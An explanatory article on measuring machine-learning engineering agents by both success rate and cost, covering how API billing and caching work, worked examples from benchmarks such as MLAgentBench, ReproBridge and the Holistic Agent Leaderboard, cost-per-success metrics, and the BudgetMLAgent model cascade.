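# Measuring Machine-Learning Engineering Agents by Success Rate and Cost

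## What the agents do and how a run is billed

A machine-learning engineering agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop to build and train other models. A person supplies a problem and some data. The agent writes code, executes it, reads the result and tries again until it has something to submit. Researchers have benchmarked such agents since 2023, usually with success rate as the headline figure. Cost gets less attention, and researchers who report it calculate it in different ways, which can change which agent looks best.

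The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies the prompts, the tools, any memory of earlier steps and the method of searching among candidate solutions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* that the same model can perform very differently in different scaffolds, so a published score describes a model and a scaffold together. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and the success rate is the share of runs that reach the benchmark's threshold.

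### A run on a Kaggle task

Many benchmark tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. *MARS* (2026) defines such a task by a written description, a dataset and a metric. The agent must deliver a full pipeline that processes the data, trains a model and validates it.

In Kaggle's introductory house-price competition, for example, entrants receive a table of houses with their features and sale prices, and must predict the prices missing from a second table. An agent starts by reading the description, which gives the metric and the format of the submission file. It lists the files and prints a few rows, and may notice that some columns have gaps and others contain words where a model needs numbers. It then writes a script that fixes these columns, sets aside a fifth of the priced houses and trains a model on the rest. The scaffold runs the script and returns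 the output, which on a first attempt is often an error message. The agent corrects the script, runs it again and reads the model's error on the houses it set aside. It then tries new features, another type of model or different settings. When it has no more changes to try, or runs out of steps or time, it writes its predictions to a file and submits them, and a grader compares them with the hidden prices.

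In Zhou and colleagues' formal description of the loop, the model receives the task specification and every earlier action and result at each step, then produces the next action. The environment carries out the action and appends the result to the history. The loop ends when the agent submits or reaches a step limit. Some scaffolds arrange the attempts as a tree. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), writing a complete script creates a new root, patching a script creates a child, and executing a script attaches the logs, errors and scores to its node. The agent can then abandon a poor line of work and return to a better one.

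This resembles how a coding agent repairs a software bug, but the trials take much longer. Tests of a bug fix run in seconds. In the machine-learning tasks that Zhou and colleagues studied, a single code execution took nearly 200 seconds on average, mostly because the datasets were large, and earlier researchers had allowed agents up to 24 hours per task. Some trials take far longer. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had agents re-run the experiments in published papers. At the training speed observed in one session, each variant of a model would have needed 7 to 92 hours. The session had 24 hours for the whole paper and did not finish.

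Success is also a matter of degree. A bug fix either passes its tests or fails, whereas a model that predicts house prices can always be a little more accurate. Benchmark designers therefore have to set a threshold for success, such as a fixed improvement over a simple baseline or the score that would have won a medal in the original competition. A run that falls just short of the threshold counts as a failure and costs as much as one that reaches it. The agent cannot see its score on the hidden data, so it has to use examples it held back from training to judge whether another round of training is worth paying for.

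### MLAgentBench and its ten per cent rule

*Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford University, introduced MLAgentBench, an early benchmark of this kind with 15 tasks. Some tasks used well-worn datasets, such as cifar10 (classifying small images) and imdb (judging whether a film review is positive). Others were Kaggle competitions, including four that had opened only two to ten months earlier, which reduced the chance that they were in the language model's training data. The benchmark also included research problems, such as BabyLM, in which the agent trains a language model on only 10 million words, and tasks in which the agent had to make existing code run faster. Two further tasks, on writing research tools, had no numerical score. The later version, *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), has 13 tasks.

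The agent could read, write, copy and edit files, execute Python scripts and declare a final answer. It also had compound actions, such as summarising a long file or editing a script from a short instruction. Each compound action made a separate call to a language model, so one action could add several charges to the bill. Huang and colleagues ran agents using Anthropic's Claude-1 model 25 times with up to 50 actions per run, but ran agents using OpenAI's GPT-4 only 8 times with up to 30 actions because GPT-4 calls were expensive.

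According to the *MLAgentBench* project page, a run succeeds if its result at the last step improves on the average performance of the starter code's baseline by more than 10%. An agent that finds a good model halfway through and then spoils it therefore fails. The baseline affects the difficulty even more. On several tasks, including imdb and house-price, the starter code did not run by itself, so Huang and colleagues used trivial random predictions as the baseline. For imdb, that baseline had an accuracy of 0.5, so a successful run must exceed 0.55, or 0.60 if the 10% means percentage points. Either is far below what a competent sentiment classifier achieves. The same rule is much harder to satisfy where the starter code already contains a reasonable model.

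Results varied accordingly. The GPT-4 agent succeeded in almost 90% of runs on one established dataset and in none on BabyLM. In the 2024 version, the best agent, using Claude 3 Opus, averaged 37.5%. Those models are long out of date, so the numbers are only of historical interest. The design has lasted better, and so has the point Huang and colleagues made that the cost of a run, which they put at a few dollars, becomes significant when divided by the success rate. If a run costs $2 and a quarter of runs succeed, each success costs $8 on average, because the user also pays for the failed runs.

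### What the provider charges for

Most agents use their model through an API, which lets a program send text to the provider and receive text back. The provider charges by the token, a piece of text that is on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and lists its prices per million tokens.

In 2024, calculating the cost of a run could be simple. *BudgetMLAgent* (Gandhi, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2024) multiplied the number of input tokens by the input price and the number of output tokens by the output price, then added the two. Input is everything the scaffold sends to the model: the instructions, task description and history. Output is everything the model generates, and it costs more per token because the model produces it one token at a time.

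Many current models reason at length before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, the API does not show this reasoning, but its tokens still take up space in the model's context. The provider charges for them as output, so a model that reasons for 2,000 tokens and then writes a 400-token patch has used 2,400 output tokens, most of which a cost estimate based only on the visible answer would miss.

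Caching also complicates the bill. When a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charge a reduced rate for the repeated part. The match has to run from the first token onward, so a scaffold that changes a word near the top of its prompt loses the discount on everything after it. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the cached rate at roughly one tenth of the normal input price. That fraction no longer applies to every model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million tokens for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads, so a cached token is billed at one fortieth of the input price. Some providers also charge for putting text into the cache. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists $5 for ordinary input, $25 for output, $0.50 for a cache read, and either $6.25 for a cache write that lasts five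 minutes or $10 for one that lasts an hour.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, accordingly give the cost of each model call four terms. With F for fresh input tokens, W for tokens written to the cache, R for tokens read from it, O for output tokens including reasoning, and p for the price of each kind, the cost of a run is:

cost = sum over all calls of (F × p_fresh + W × p_write + R × p_read + O × p_output)

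Adding up the cost of each call is safer than multiplying the run's total tokens by a fixed price, because prices can depend on the length of the prompt. In *Persistent Retrieval for Conversational Agents* (2026), the input price doubles from $2.50 to $5 per million tokens once a call exceeds 272,000 input tokens, and the output price rises from $15 to $22.50. Small errors in the cached rate also matter. Bai and colleagues quote GPT-5's cached price as one tenth of its input price, but their printed formula uses one fifth, which would double the charge for every cached token.

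### Why a growing history dominates the bill

A language model retains nothing between calls, so a simple scaffold resends the whole history on every turn. Suppose the instructions and task description take 2,000 tokens, and that on each turn the model writes 500 tokens and the tools return another 500. The history grows by 1,000 tokens a turn, so the first call sends 2,000 input tokens, the second 3,000 and the twentieth 21,000. Over the 20 turns, the run uses 230,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. In general, a run of *n* turns that starts with *P* tokens and adds *a* tokens per turn sends *nP* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

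For this example, the table uses prices per million tokens of $3 for fresh input, $15 for output, $3.75 for cache writes and $0.30 for cache reads. The last column assumes that every repeated token is read from the cache and every new one is written to it.

| Turns | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 230,000 | 10,000 | $0.84 | $0.29 |
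| 100 | 5,150,000 | 50,000 | $16.20 | $2.64 |

The 100-turn run has five times as many turns as the 20-turn run but about 22 times as much input. Without caching, input accounts for 82% of the cost of the short run and 95% of the cost of the long one. Caching discounts input heavily enough that input and output cost about the same in the short run. In the long run, the volume of input outweighs the discount, so input makes up 72% of the cost, and cache reads alone make up more than half of the total.

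A scaffold can avoid this growth by sending less. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares resending all of a conversation that grows by 500 tokens a turn with holding the context to 4,000 tokens. It calculates that resending everything takes about 6 times as much input over 100 turns and 13 times as much over 200. The original MLAgentBench agent limited its context by sending its most recent steps and notes retrieved from a log, but Huang and colleagues still reported that the vast majority of its tokens were prompt tokens repeated from step to step.

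Records of real coding agents show the same pattern. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) re-priced 600 published software-engineering runs, whose median length ranged from 60 to 134 turns depending on the model and scaffold. With a simulated cache, 98.6% of input tokens were cache reads, and an estimate that charged all input at the full price was about seven times too high. The number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in (log) cost, while the average size of tool outputs accounted for 4%. Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest expense in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's work on 500 software issues. They also ran each problem four times per model, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, so a single run is a poor guide to an agent's average cost.

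The simulation by Kumar and Pandey assumes nearly ideal caching, which live services do not always deliver. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% on web-research tasks across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In machine-learning work, the cache may also expire during a training job, since an entry may last only five minutes and the job may last hours. In the 100-turn example, the final call sends 101,000 tokens. Reading nearly all of them from the cache costs about $0.03, but writing them all to the cache again after it has expired costs $0.38.

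### ReproBridge: 8.48 billion tokens for $3,165

ReproBridge is a current example with enough detail to check the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo and Google, had agents reproduce 1,029 measurements from 36 machine-learning papers. The agents install software, train models and read logs, much as they would in a Kaggle competition, but they have to match a result and get no credit for beating it. A measurement counted as a success if it fell inside an interval built from five human-verified reproductions and a separate auditing agent did not invalidate it. Each agent had one session per paper, and the published figures are averages over three full evaluations.

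Starting from the papers' released code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 8.48 billion tokens at a cost of $3,165 per evaluation, or about 236 million tokens and $88 per paper. The average price was $0.37 per million tokens. Wang and colleagues used the same four prices as the table above, so this average was slightly above the price of a cache read and about an eighth of the price of fresh input. If every token had been billed at the fresh input price of $3 per million, the evaluation would have cost $25,440, and billing output at its own higher price would have raised the total further.

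The average price also implies that at least 97% of the tokens were cache reads. All other tokens cost at least $3 per million, so they can have made up at most 2.7% of the total if the average was $0.37. The cache reads cost at least $2,475, or 78% of the bill.

Wang and colleagues tested three other models in the same way. The last two columns here follow from their figures by division.

| Model | Success rate | Tokens (billions) | API cost | Cost per million tokens | Cost per success |
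|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 8.48 | $3,165 | $0.37 | $4.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 4.98 | $1,726 | $0.35 | $2.19 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 3.01 | $3,480 | $1.16 | $3.79 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 2.24 | $392 | $0.17 | $0.56 |

A buyer can't judge cost from token counts alone. Opus 5 used about a third as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6 yet cost 10% more, because its prices are higher and its average token cost more. Opus 5 also succeeded more often, though, so it cost less per success. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed most often but was by far the cheapest per success. It is a good bargain only for buyers who can tolerate the failures or detect them cheaply. Wang and colleagues caution that the scaffolds differed between vendors, so the gaps do not reflect the models alone. The cost totals include failed attempts and some work outside the 1,029 scored measurements.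 They exclude the cost of auditing and of the eight H100 GPUs used for the GPU experiments.

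## Two studies that put cost beside accuracy: AI Agents That Matter and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Cost columns like ReproBridge's were rare two years earlier. In July 2024, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton University argued in *AI Agents That Matter* that nobody could interpret an agent's accuracy without knowing its cost. They re-ran three published coding agents with high reported scores, recorded their costs and compared the agents with very simple strategies.

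The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem describes a function and gives some example tests, and a grader checks the finished function against further tests that the agent does not see. All three published agents ran their code on example tests. If it failed, LDB debugged the program, LATS searched a tree of alternative solutions, and Reflexion had the model write down what had gone wrong before trying again.

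The simplest baseline, retry, called the same model up to five times and stopped at the first program that passed the example tests. Warming did the same but gradually raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5, which makes the model's output more random. Escalation started with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and switched to the next model each time the example tests failed, first GPT-3.5, then Llama-3 70B, then GPT-4. This is an early example of a cascade, which BudgetMLAgent applies to machine-learning tasks. The table gives averages over five repetitions, at April 2024 prices.

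| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming was as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored five points lower. When Kapoor and colleagues repeated the experiment with older versions of the models, which were less likely to have seen the problems in training, LATS cost 93 times as much as warming. Warming was cheap because it retried only the problems whose solutions had failed their tests. It cost 27% more than calling GPT-4 once per problem and scored 3.6 points higher.

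HumanEval is an easy benchmark, and Kapoor and colleagues left open whether planning, reflection and debugging help on harder programming tasks. Their baselines also relied on example tests that run almost instantly and usually identify a wrong program. Machine-learning agents have no such tests, and each retry may require another training job, so simple retrying may work less well for them.

### Why accuracy alone cannot show progress

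The case for reporting cost does not depend on HumanEval. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent can recognise a correct answer when it has one, then *k* independent attempts succeed with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time reaches 83% with five attempts and 97% with ten, with no improvement in its design. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to zero with one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone therefore favors whoever spends the most.

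Reporting accuracy without cost also misleads researchers who are not concerned with cost. Suppose someone adds a reflection step to an agent and accuracy goes up. The step also adds model calls, which might have raised accuracy by themselves. Only a comparison with a plain agent that spends the same amount can show whether reflection itself helped. None of the papers that introduced LDB, LATS and Reflexion reported running cost as a headline figure, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no agent paper that had tested its design against retry, warming or escalation on HumanEval.

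The table also shows that retrying has limits. GPT-4 solved 89.6% of the problems in one call. If every attempt at every problem had the same 89.6% chance of success, five attempts would solve more than 99.9% of them, but the retry baseline reached only 92.0%. Failures cluster on problems that the model gets wrong nearly every time, and some wrong programs pass the example tests, which ends the retries early. The usual formula for cost per success, discussed below, assumes that neither happens.

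### Evaluating a model and choosing a system

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish two purposes of evaluation. In model evaluation, researchers want to know which changes to architecture or training data improve a model. Dollar cost is a poor measure for this. Prices usually fall over time, so old results stop being comparable with new ones, and a large provider may charge less simply because it operates at scale. Researchers therefore tend to control for the number of parameters or the amount of computation used in training.

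In downstream evaluation, a developer is choosing which model or agent to put in a product and needs to know the price. Technical proxies for price can be badly wrong. Mistral, a French AI company, promoted one of its models with a chart that used active parameters, the parameters used to process each token, in place of cost. By that measure, its Mixtral 8x7B cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but Anyscale, a company that hosted both models, charged twice as much for Mixtral in June 2024.

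A benchmark can also give a misleading picture of costs because of how it presents the questions. NovelQA tests models on questions about whole novels, and supplies each novel once, followed by all the questions about it. A reader would normally ask the questions one at a time, and the model would have to process the novel again for each. Kapoor and colleagues compared supplying the whole novel with retrieval, in which a program finds the relevant passages and sends only those. The two methods were about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much as supplying the whole novel under NovelQA's procedure, but less than a twentieth as much when the questions were asked separately.

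Their remedy for changing prices was to publish input and output token counts beside the dollar figures, so a later reader can recalculate the cost. If the agent used prompt caching, that reader would also need the number of tokens read from and written to the cache.

AI Agents That Matter also separates the fixed cost of designing an agent from the variable cost of running it. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, an automatic search for shorter prompts cut running costs by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3 70B while keeping accuracy about the same. The searches cost $2.71 and $3.84, and paid for themselves within 1,350 tasks when compared with a standard configuration. That expense is negligible for a company that answers a million questions, but a team that wants to train one model for one dataset could spend more on tuning the agent than on running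 it.

### The Pareto frontier and its convex hull

When agents are measured on both success and cost, there is often no single best agent. The usual way to narrow the field is to keep only the agents on the Pareto frontier. An agent is off the frontier if another does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

Suppose agent A succeeds on 40% of tasks at $1 a run, agent B on 50% at $3 and agent C on 80% at $5. All three are on the frontier because each more expensive agent has a higher success rate. But a buyer with many tasks can toss a coin to send each one to A or C. The average cost is then $3 and the average success rate is 60%, compared with B's 50% for the same cost. The convex hull is the frontier when such mixtures are included, and B falls below it.

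Kapoor and colleagues drew their frontier this way, and a single GPT-4 call dropped out of it for the same reason. A buyer who used warming on 76% of the HumanEval problems and escalation on the rest would spend the same $1.93 as with the GPT-4 call, and could expect to solve 91.2% of the problems instead of 89.6%.

The hull suits people with many similar tasks and a budget for the whole batch. Someone who must keep every run under $4 can't use C, so B may be the right choice.

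An agent's place on the frontier can also depend on a difference that may be noise. LDB with GPT-4 beat warming by 0.1 percentage points, about a sixth of one HumanEval problem, and cost 2.6 times as much. Its higher average score would put it on the frontier, but each agent's score varied by far more than 0.1 points across its five runs, so Kapoor and colleagues treated the two as equally accurate.

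### Cost per success

A frontier can leave a buyer with several candidates. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combined the two measures into one, borrowing from the economics of production. Let *C* be the expected cost of one attempt at a problem and *R* the probability that the attempt is correct. The expected cost of obtaining one correct answer is

cost per success = *C* / *R*

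If each attempt costs *C* and succeeds independently with probability *R*, the first success takes 1/*R* attempts on average, so its expected cost is *C*/*R*. *Efficient Agents* (2025) applies this measure to agents, though its formula for *C* leaves out caching.

In the example above, A costs $2.50 per success, B $6 and C $6.25. If the buyer can keep retrying until an attempt succeeds, A is the best value. If each task allows only one attempt, cost per success is less useful for choosing between them. Moving from A to C costs $4 more and adds 0.4 successes per task, so each additional success costs $10. C is then the better choice whenever a success is worth more than $10 to the buyer, even though it has the highest cost per success.

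Retrying until success also requires the attempts to be independent. On HumanEval, dividing each agent's total cost by the number of problems it solved gives about 0.04 cents per success for a single GPT-3.5 call and 1.6 cents for warming, which makes GPT-3.5 look roughly 40 times better value. But the single call left 43 of the 164 problems unsolved, and retrying won't help with problems where GPT-3.5 makes the same mistake every time.

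The buyer must also be able to tell when an attempt has succeeded. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) works out what happens when an imperfect checker decides whether to stop. Let *s* be the probability that the checker accepts an attempt, *r* = 1 − *s* the probability that it rejects one, and *M* the maximum number of attempts. The expected number of attempts is

(1 − *r*^*M*) / *s*

If an agent is right a quarter of the time at $2 a run, and a free checker accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones, the checker accepts 32.5% of attempts. Without a cap on attempts, the agent stops after about 3.1 attempts on average, at a cost of $6.15. That is less than the $8 that *C*/*R* gives, but 23% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the agent is limited to three attempts and the buyer keeps the last answer even if the checker rejected it, the average cost falls to $4.26, but 47% of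 the final answers are wrong. A machine-learning agent that relies on a noisy validation score has a similar problem, and its checks usually cost money.

When *R* is zero, the cost per success is infinite. This is reasonable for one problem that an agent can never solve, but awkward for a benchmark that contains a few such problems. Erol and colleagues kept the result finite by adding a human expert as a fallback. For each problem, they took the model's cost per success or the expert's estimated fee, whichever was lower. On AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, the average cost per problem was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B and the expert, and $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini in place of Llama. On two-digit addition, which Llama could do, it was about 400 times cheaper than OpenAI's o1.

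Changing the definition of success can change the ranking too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times. GPT-5.6-sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at $0.127, and GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth. When success meant solving a task in all 20 trials, GPT-6 Astra rose to second and GPT-5.6-sol fell to third.

The size of the change depends on how consistent a model is. For a model that never failed, a task solved in all 20 trials would cost exactly 20 times as much as a successful attempt. The ratio was 28 for Claude Opus 5 ($13.30 against $0.475) and 52 for GPT-5.4 ($6.80 against $0.131), so Opus 5's rate of solving tasks in all 20 trials was 71% of its ordinary success rate, while GPT-5.4's was 39%. GPT-5.4 was still cheaper by both measures, but its customers would see more tasks that succeed on some attempts and fail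 on others.

### Two ways to average over tasks

Two common ways of combining results from a benchmark's tasks into one cost per success can give very different figures. The first calculates *C*/*R* for each task and averages the results, as Erol and colleagues do. The second divides the average cost of all runs by the overall success rate, as the ReproBridge figures in the previous section do.

Suppose every run costs $1, and an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at an easy task and 10% at a hard one.

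| | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | $1 | 90% | $1.11 |
| Hard task | $1 | 10% | $10.00 |
| Average of the two ratios | | | $5.56 |
| Ratio of the two averages | $1 | 50% | $2.00 |

Someone who needs both tasks solved and retries each until it succeeds will spend an average of $5.56 per task. Someone who gives both tasks the same number of attempts and doesn't mind which ones succeed will spend an average of $2 per success, and nine in ten of those successes will be on the easy task. Adding a third task that the agent never solves makes the first figure infinite but raises the second only to $3.

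If every task costs the same per run, the average of the ratios is never lower than the ratio of the averages. When costs differ, either can be lower. The average of ratios is also much harder to estimate, because it depends on every task's success rate. With three attempts per task, an agent that solves a task one time in ten will record no success 73% of the time, making the estimated cost per success on that task infinite. The ratio of averages is more stable, but it can hide a group of tasks on which the agent almost never succeeds. A report that gives only one number for cost per success should therefore state which calculation produced it.

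### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In October 2025 the Princeton group and collaborators at other institutions published a much larger comparison, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). They ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, and the 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. One program launched all the agents on hundreds of virtual machines, logged their model calls and priced the tokens at the rates of 24 September 2025. The benchmarks covered coding, web navigation, customer service and scientific work. The two closest to machine-learning engineering were CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce computational research papers, and ScienceAgentBench, in which they analyse and plot data.

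Expensive models were seldom on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, was on it only for CORE-Bench Hard. The group did not run it on Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, because they expected the runs to cost about $20,000. GPT-5, at $1.25 and $10, was on the frontier for four benchmarks, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 and $0.40, for seven. On average, less than a third of the models tested on a benchmark were on its frontier.

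An agent can be on this frontier even if its accuracy is low. Kapoor and colleagues started their convex hulls at zero success and zero cost, since a buyer can always choose not to use an agent. The first segment of each hull therefore ends at the agent with the lowest cost per success, however often that agent fails. A very cheap model has a good chance of being on the frontier for this reason, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than a hundredth as much per token as Opus 4.1.

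The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also reports frontiers based on tokens instead of dollars. Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of the eight benchmarks it attempted, but on the dollar frontier for only one. It could reach a given accuracy with relatively few tokens, but its price per token cancelled that advantage. The token frontier gives researchers some indication of how efficiently a model works, and price changes don't affect it. Buyers need the dollar frontier, which goes out of date as soon as a provider changes its rates.

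Spending more on the same task often did not improve accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons, telling a model to reason for longer left its accuracy unchanged or lowered it. On ScienceAgentBench, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, although o4-mini cost about a fifth as much (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026, conference version).

The choice of scaffold also mattered. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and scored two points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use, which cost $1,577. Because both the model and the scaffold changed, this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the differences. Claude models generally did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct, so a buyer would have to test combinations.

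### Costs that the leaderboard counted twice

Some of the leaderboard's dollar figures are wrong. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated costs from the Princeton group's published logs. A scaffold often calls a model through a wrapper, a layer of code that passes the request to the provider. The logging software recorded the same token count for both the wrapper's call and the provider's, and the leaderboard added the two counts together.

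The error affected only some agents. Reported usage was exactly double the true figure in 70 of the 134 runs with logs and correct in 46. Of the 94 leaderboard rows that Liu could match to a log, 44 listed a doubled cost. For example, one Opus 4.1 agent was listed at $149.98 on an airline customer-service benchmark, but its true cost was $74.99. Uneven doubling can push an agent off a frontier where it belongs, whereas doubling every cost would have left the frontiers' shape unchanged.

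The correction matters less for large cost gaps than for small ones. If the error doubled the Browser-Use cost on Online Mind2Web but left the SeeAct cost correct, Browser-Use would still cost 4.6 times as much. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the site lists two agents with the same 9.2% accuracy, but one cost $111.11 and the other $1.74. Liu found that the error did not affect the cheaper agent's scaffold but roughly doubled the reported costs of most runs in the other scaffolds, so the real cost ratio may be closer to 32 than 64.

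Success rates on the airline benchmark were also faulty. The grader ran only if a conversation ended in a particular way, and the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold often ended conversations differently. Only 51% of its episodes received a grade, and the rest counted as failures. When Liu graded every episode on the 41 tasks that involved the airline's database, the scaffold's accuracy on those tasks rose from 30% to 43%. That would reduce its cost per success by 30%, before any correction to the cost.

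The maintainers confirmed the errors in October 2026 and added warnings to the site, but as of 3 November they had not recalculated the costs. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site now counts 26,597 runs. The team has stopped adding new models in order to study reliability, so the site does not show what current models achieve for their price. The site describes CORE-Bench as solved. Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold scored 77.8% for $87, or 95.5% after people corrected the grading by hand. The best result with the earlier scaffold was 51.1%, by Opus 4.1, at a listed cost of $412.

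Princeton University's newer *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found, as Bai and colleagues did, that an agent's token use, which affects cost, varies widely from run to run.

### When success rates tie

Many benchmark papers don't report cost at all. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, checked eight well-known papers on agent benchmarks and found that none disclosed the cost of running the models in any form.

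The omission matters more as the leading agents' success rates converge. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-analysed results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The differences in success rate among the top ten agents were too small to distinguish from chance. Six of the ten had token logs, and their median token use per run differed 7.3-fold. Costs at list prices were available for four, and their median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47, a 5.5-fold difference. The agent with the cheapest runs used the model with the highest price per token.

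These are medians, but cost per success depends on the mean, which a few very long runs can raise well above the median. The 5.5-fold gap therefore need not equal the gap in cost per success. Dong and colleagues also compared cost per accepted run between neighbouring agents with tied success rates. It separated four of five pairs on Terminal-Bench, and four of eight pairs that shared a scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. They caution that within one scaffold, such differences mostly reflect token prices and how much a model writes rather than ability.

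Models with the same success rate can also differ in the quality of their solutions. Dong and colleagues ran four models on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity and then reduce it to pass or fail. Three of the models tied on success rate. All of their runs passed a task to speed up a portfolio calculation, but Claude Opus 5's median solution was 10.9 times faster than the starting point, while the other two models' solutions were 1.3 times faster. On a task to recover a PyTorch model, the three models' median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Cost per success counts all passing runs equally, a serious omission in machine learning, where a more accurate model is usually worth more.

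Dong and colleagues advise against combining quality and cost into a single score, because the ranking then depends on the rate chosen for trading quality against cost. When they varied that rate from 0.5 to 2 on ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs of models changed places. They recommend reporting cost as a separate axis. Cost per success also fixes a rate between the two, so an agent that succeeds on 30% of tasks at $3 a run ties with one that succeeds on 90% at $9.

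## BudgetMLAgent: a free model with occasional paid help

BudgetMLAgent is a cascade, like Kapoor and colleagues' escalation baseline, but built for machine-learning engineering. Gandhi and colleagues at Tata Consultancy Services published it in 2024. It used Google's Gemini Pro, which was then free within certain limits, for most of the work and called GPT-4 at most five times per run. They reported a higher success rate than GPT-4 alone at about a seventeenth of the cost.

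The models are obsolete and the prices date from March 2024. But the results table lists the cost of each run twice, once counting Gemini as free and once at Google's pay-as-you-go rate, so readers can work out how much of the saving came from the free model.

### A planner, its workers and two routes to GPT-4

In BudgetMLAgent, Gandhi and colleagues extend the agent that Huang and colleagues built for MLAgentBench. They split it into a planner, which decides what to do next, and workers, which do it. The planner sees the task description, the available actions and the three most recent steps. It must reply in a fixed format: a reflection on the last result, an updated plan, a note of which facts it has confirmed, its reasoning, and an action with its inputs in JSON.

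The workers carry out MLAgentBench's actions. Some workers call a language model, and each of these has a one-line profile in its instructions, such as "You are an expert in editing code files." The others are ordinary programs. Workers never communicate with one another, so "multi-agent" mostly means that Gemini receives different instructions for different jobs. The original agent retrieves notes from a log, but BudgetMLAgent makes this step optional.

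In early trials, Gandhi and colleagues found that the free models read and edited files well enough but planned badly, so they used GPT-4 to help with planning. A run can reach GPT-4 in two ways. The cascade automatically moves up to the next model when Gemini has failed three times to reply in the required format, or when Gemini chooses an action that it has already taken three times in a row. The planner's list of actions also includes a request to a planning expert, which is GPT-4 with its own profile.

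Both kinds of call count towards the limit of five. Once a run reaches the limit, the request disappears from the planner's list. In some runs that Gandhi and colleagues describe, the planner repeatedly edited a script without getting it to work, then requested help. GPT-4 chose a different action, such as studying part of the file more closely before editing it again.

A limit on calls only roughly limits spending, because calls with longer prompts cost more. *BAMAS*, a later system for assembling teams of models, starts from an explicit budget. It solves an optimisation problem to choose the models, then uses reinforcement learning to decide how they work together.

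### Why it escalates single steps

BudgetMLAgent's cascade checks only the format of the reply and whether the planner is repeating itself. These checks cost almost nothing, but a bad plan can pass both, and BudgetMLAgent has no quick tests like HumanEval's to catch it. The agent then depends on Gemini to detect that it needs help.

Cascades for single questions often use a measure of confidence instead. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the small model estimates the probability that its own answer is correct. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) leaves out confidence checks that require extra generation calls, because they add to the cost that a cascade is supposed to reduce.

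BudgetMLAgent also differs from many cascades in what it escalates. A simpler design would let Gemini attempt the whole task and start again with GPT-4 if the run failed. Suppose the cheap model costs *c*₁ per run and succeeds with probability *p*₁, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and a perfect checker recognises success. The expected cost of trying the cheap model first is

*c*₁ + (1 − *p*₁) × *c*₂

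*Efficient Contextual LLM Cascades through Budget-Constrained Policy Learning* (2024) proves that the cheapest order for trying models starts with the one that has the lowest cost per success, which is its cost divided by its probability of success.

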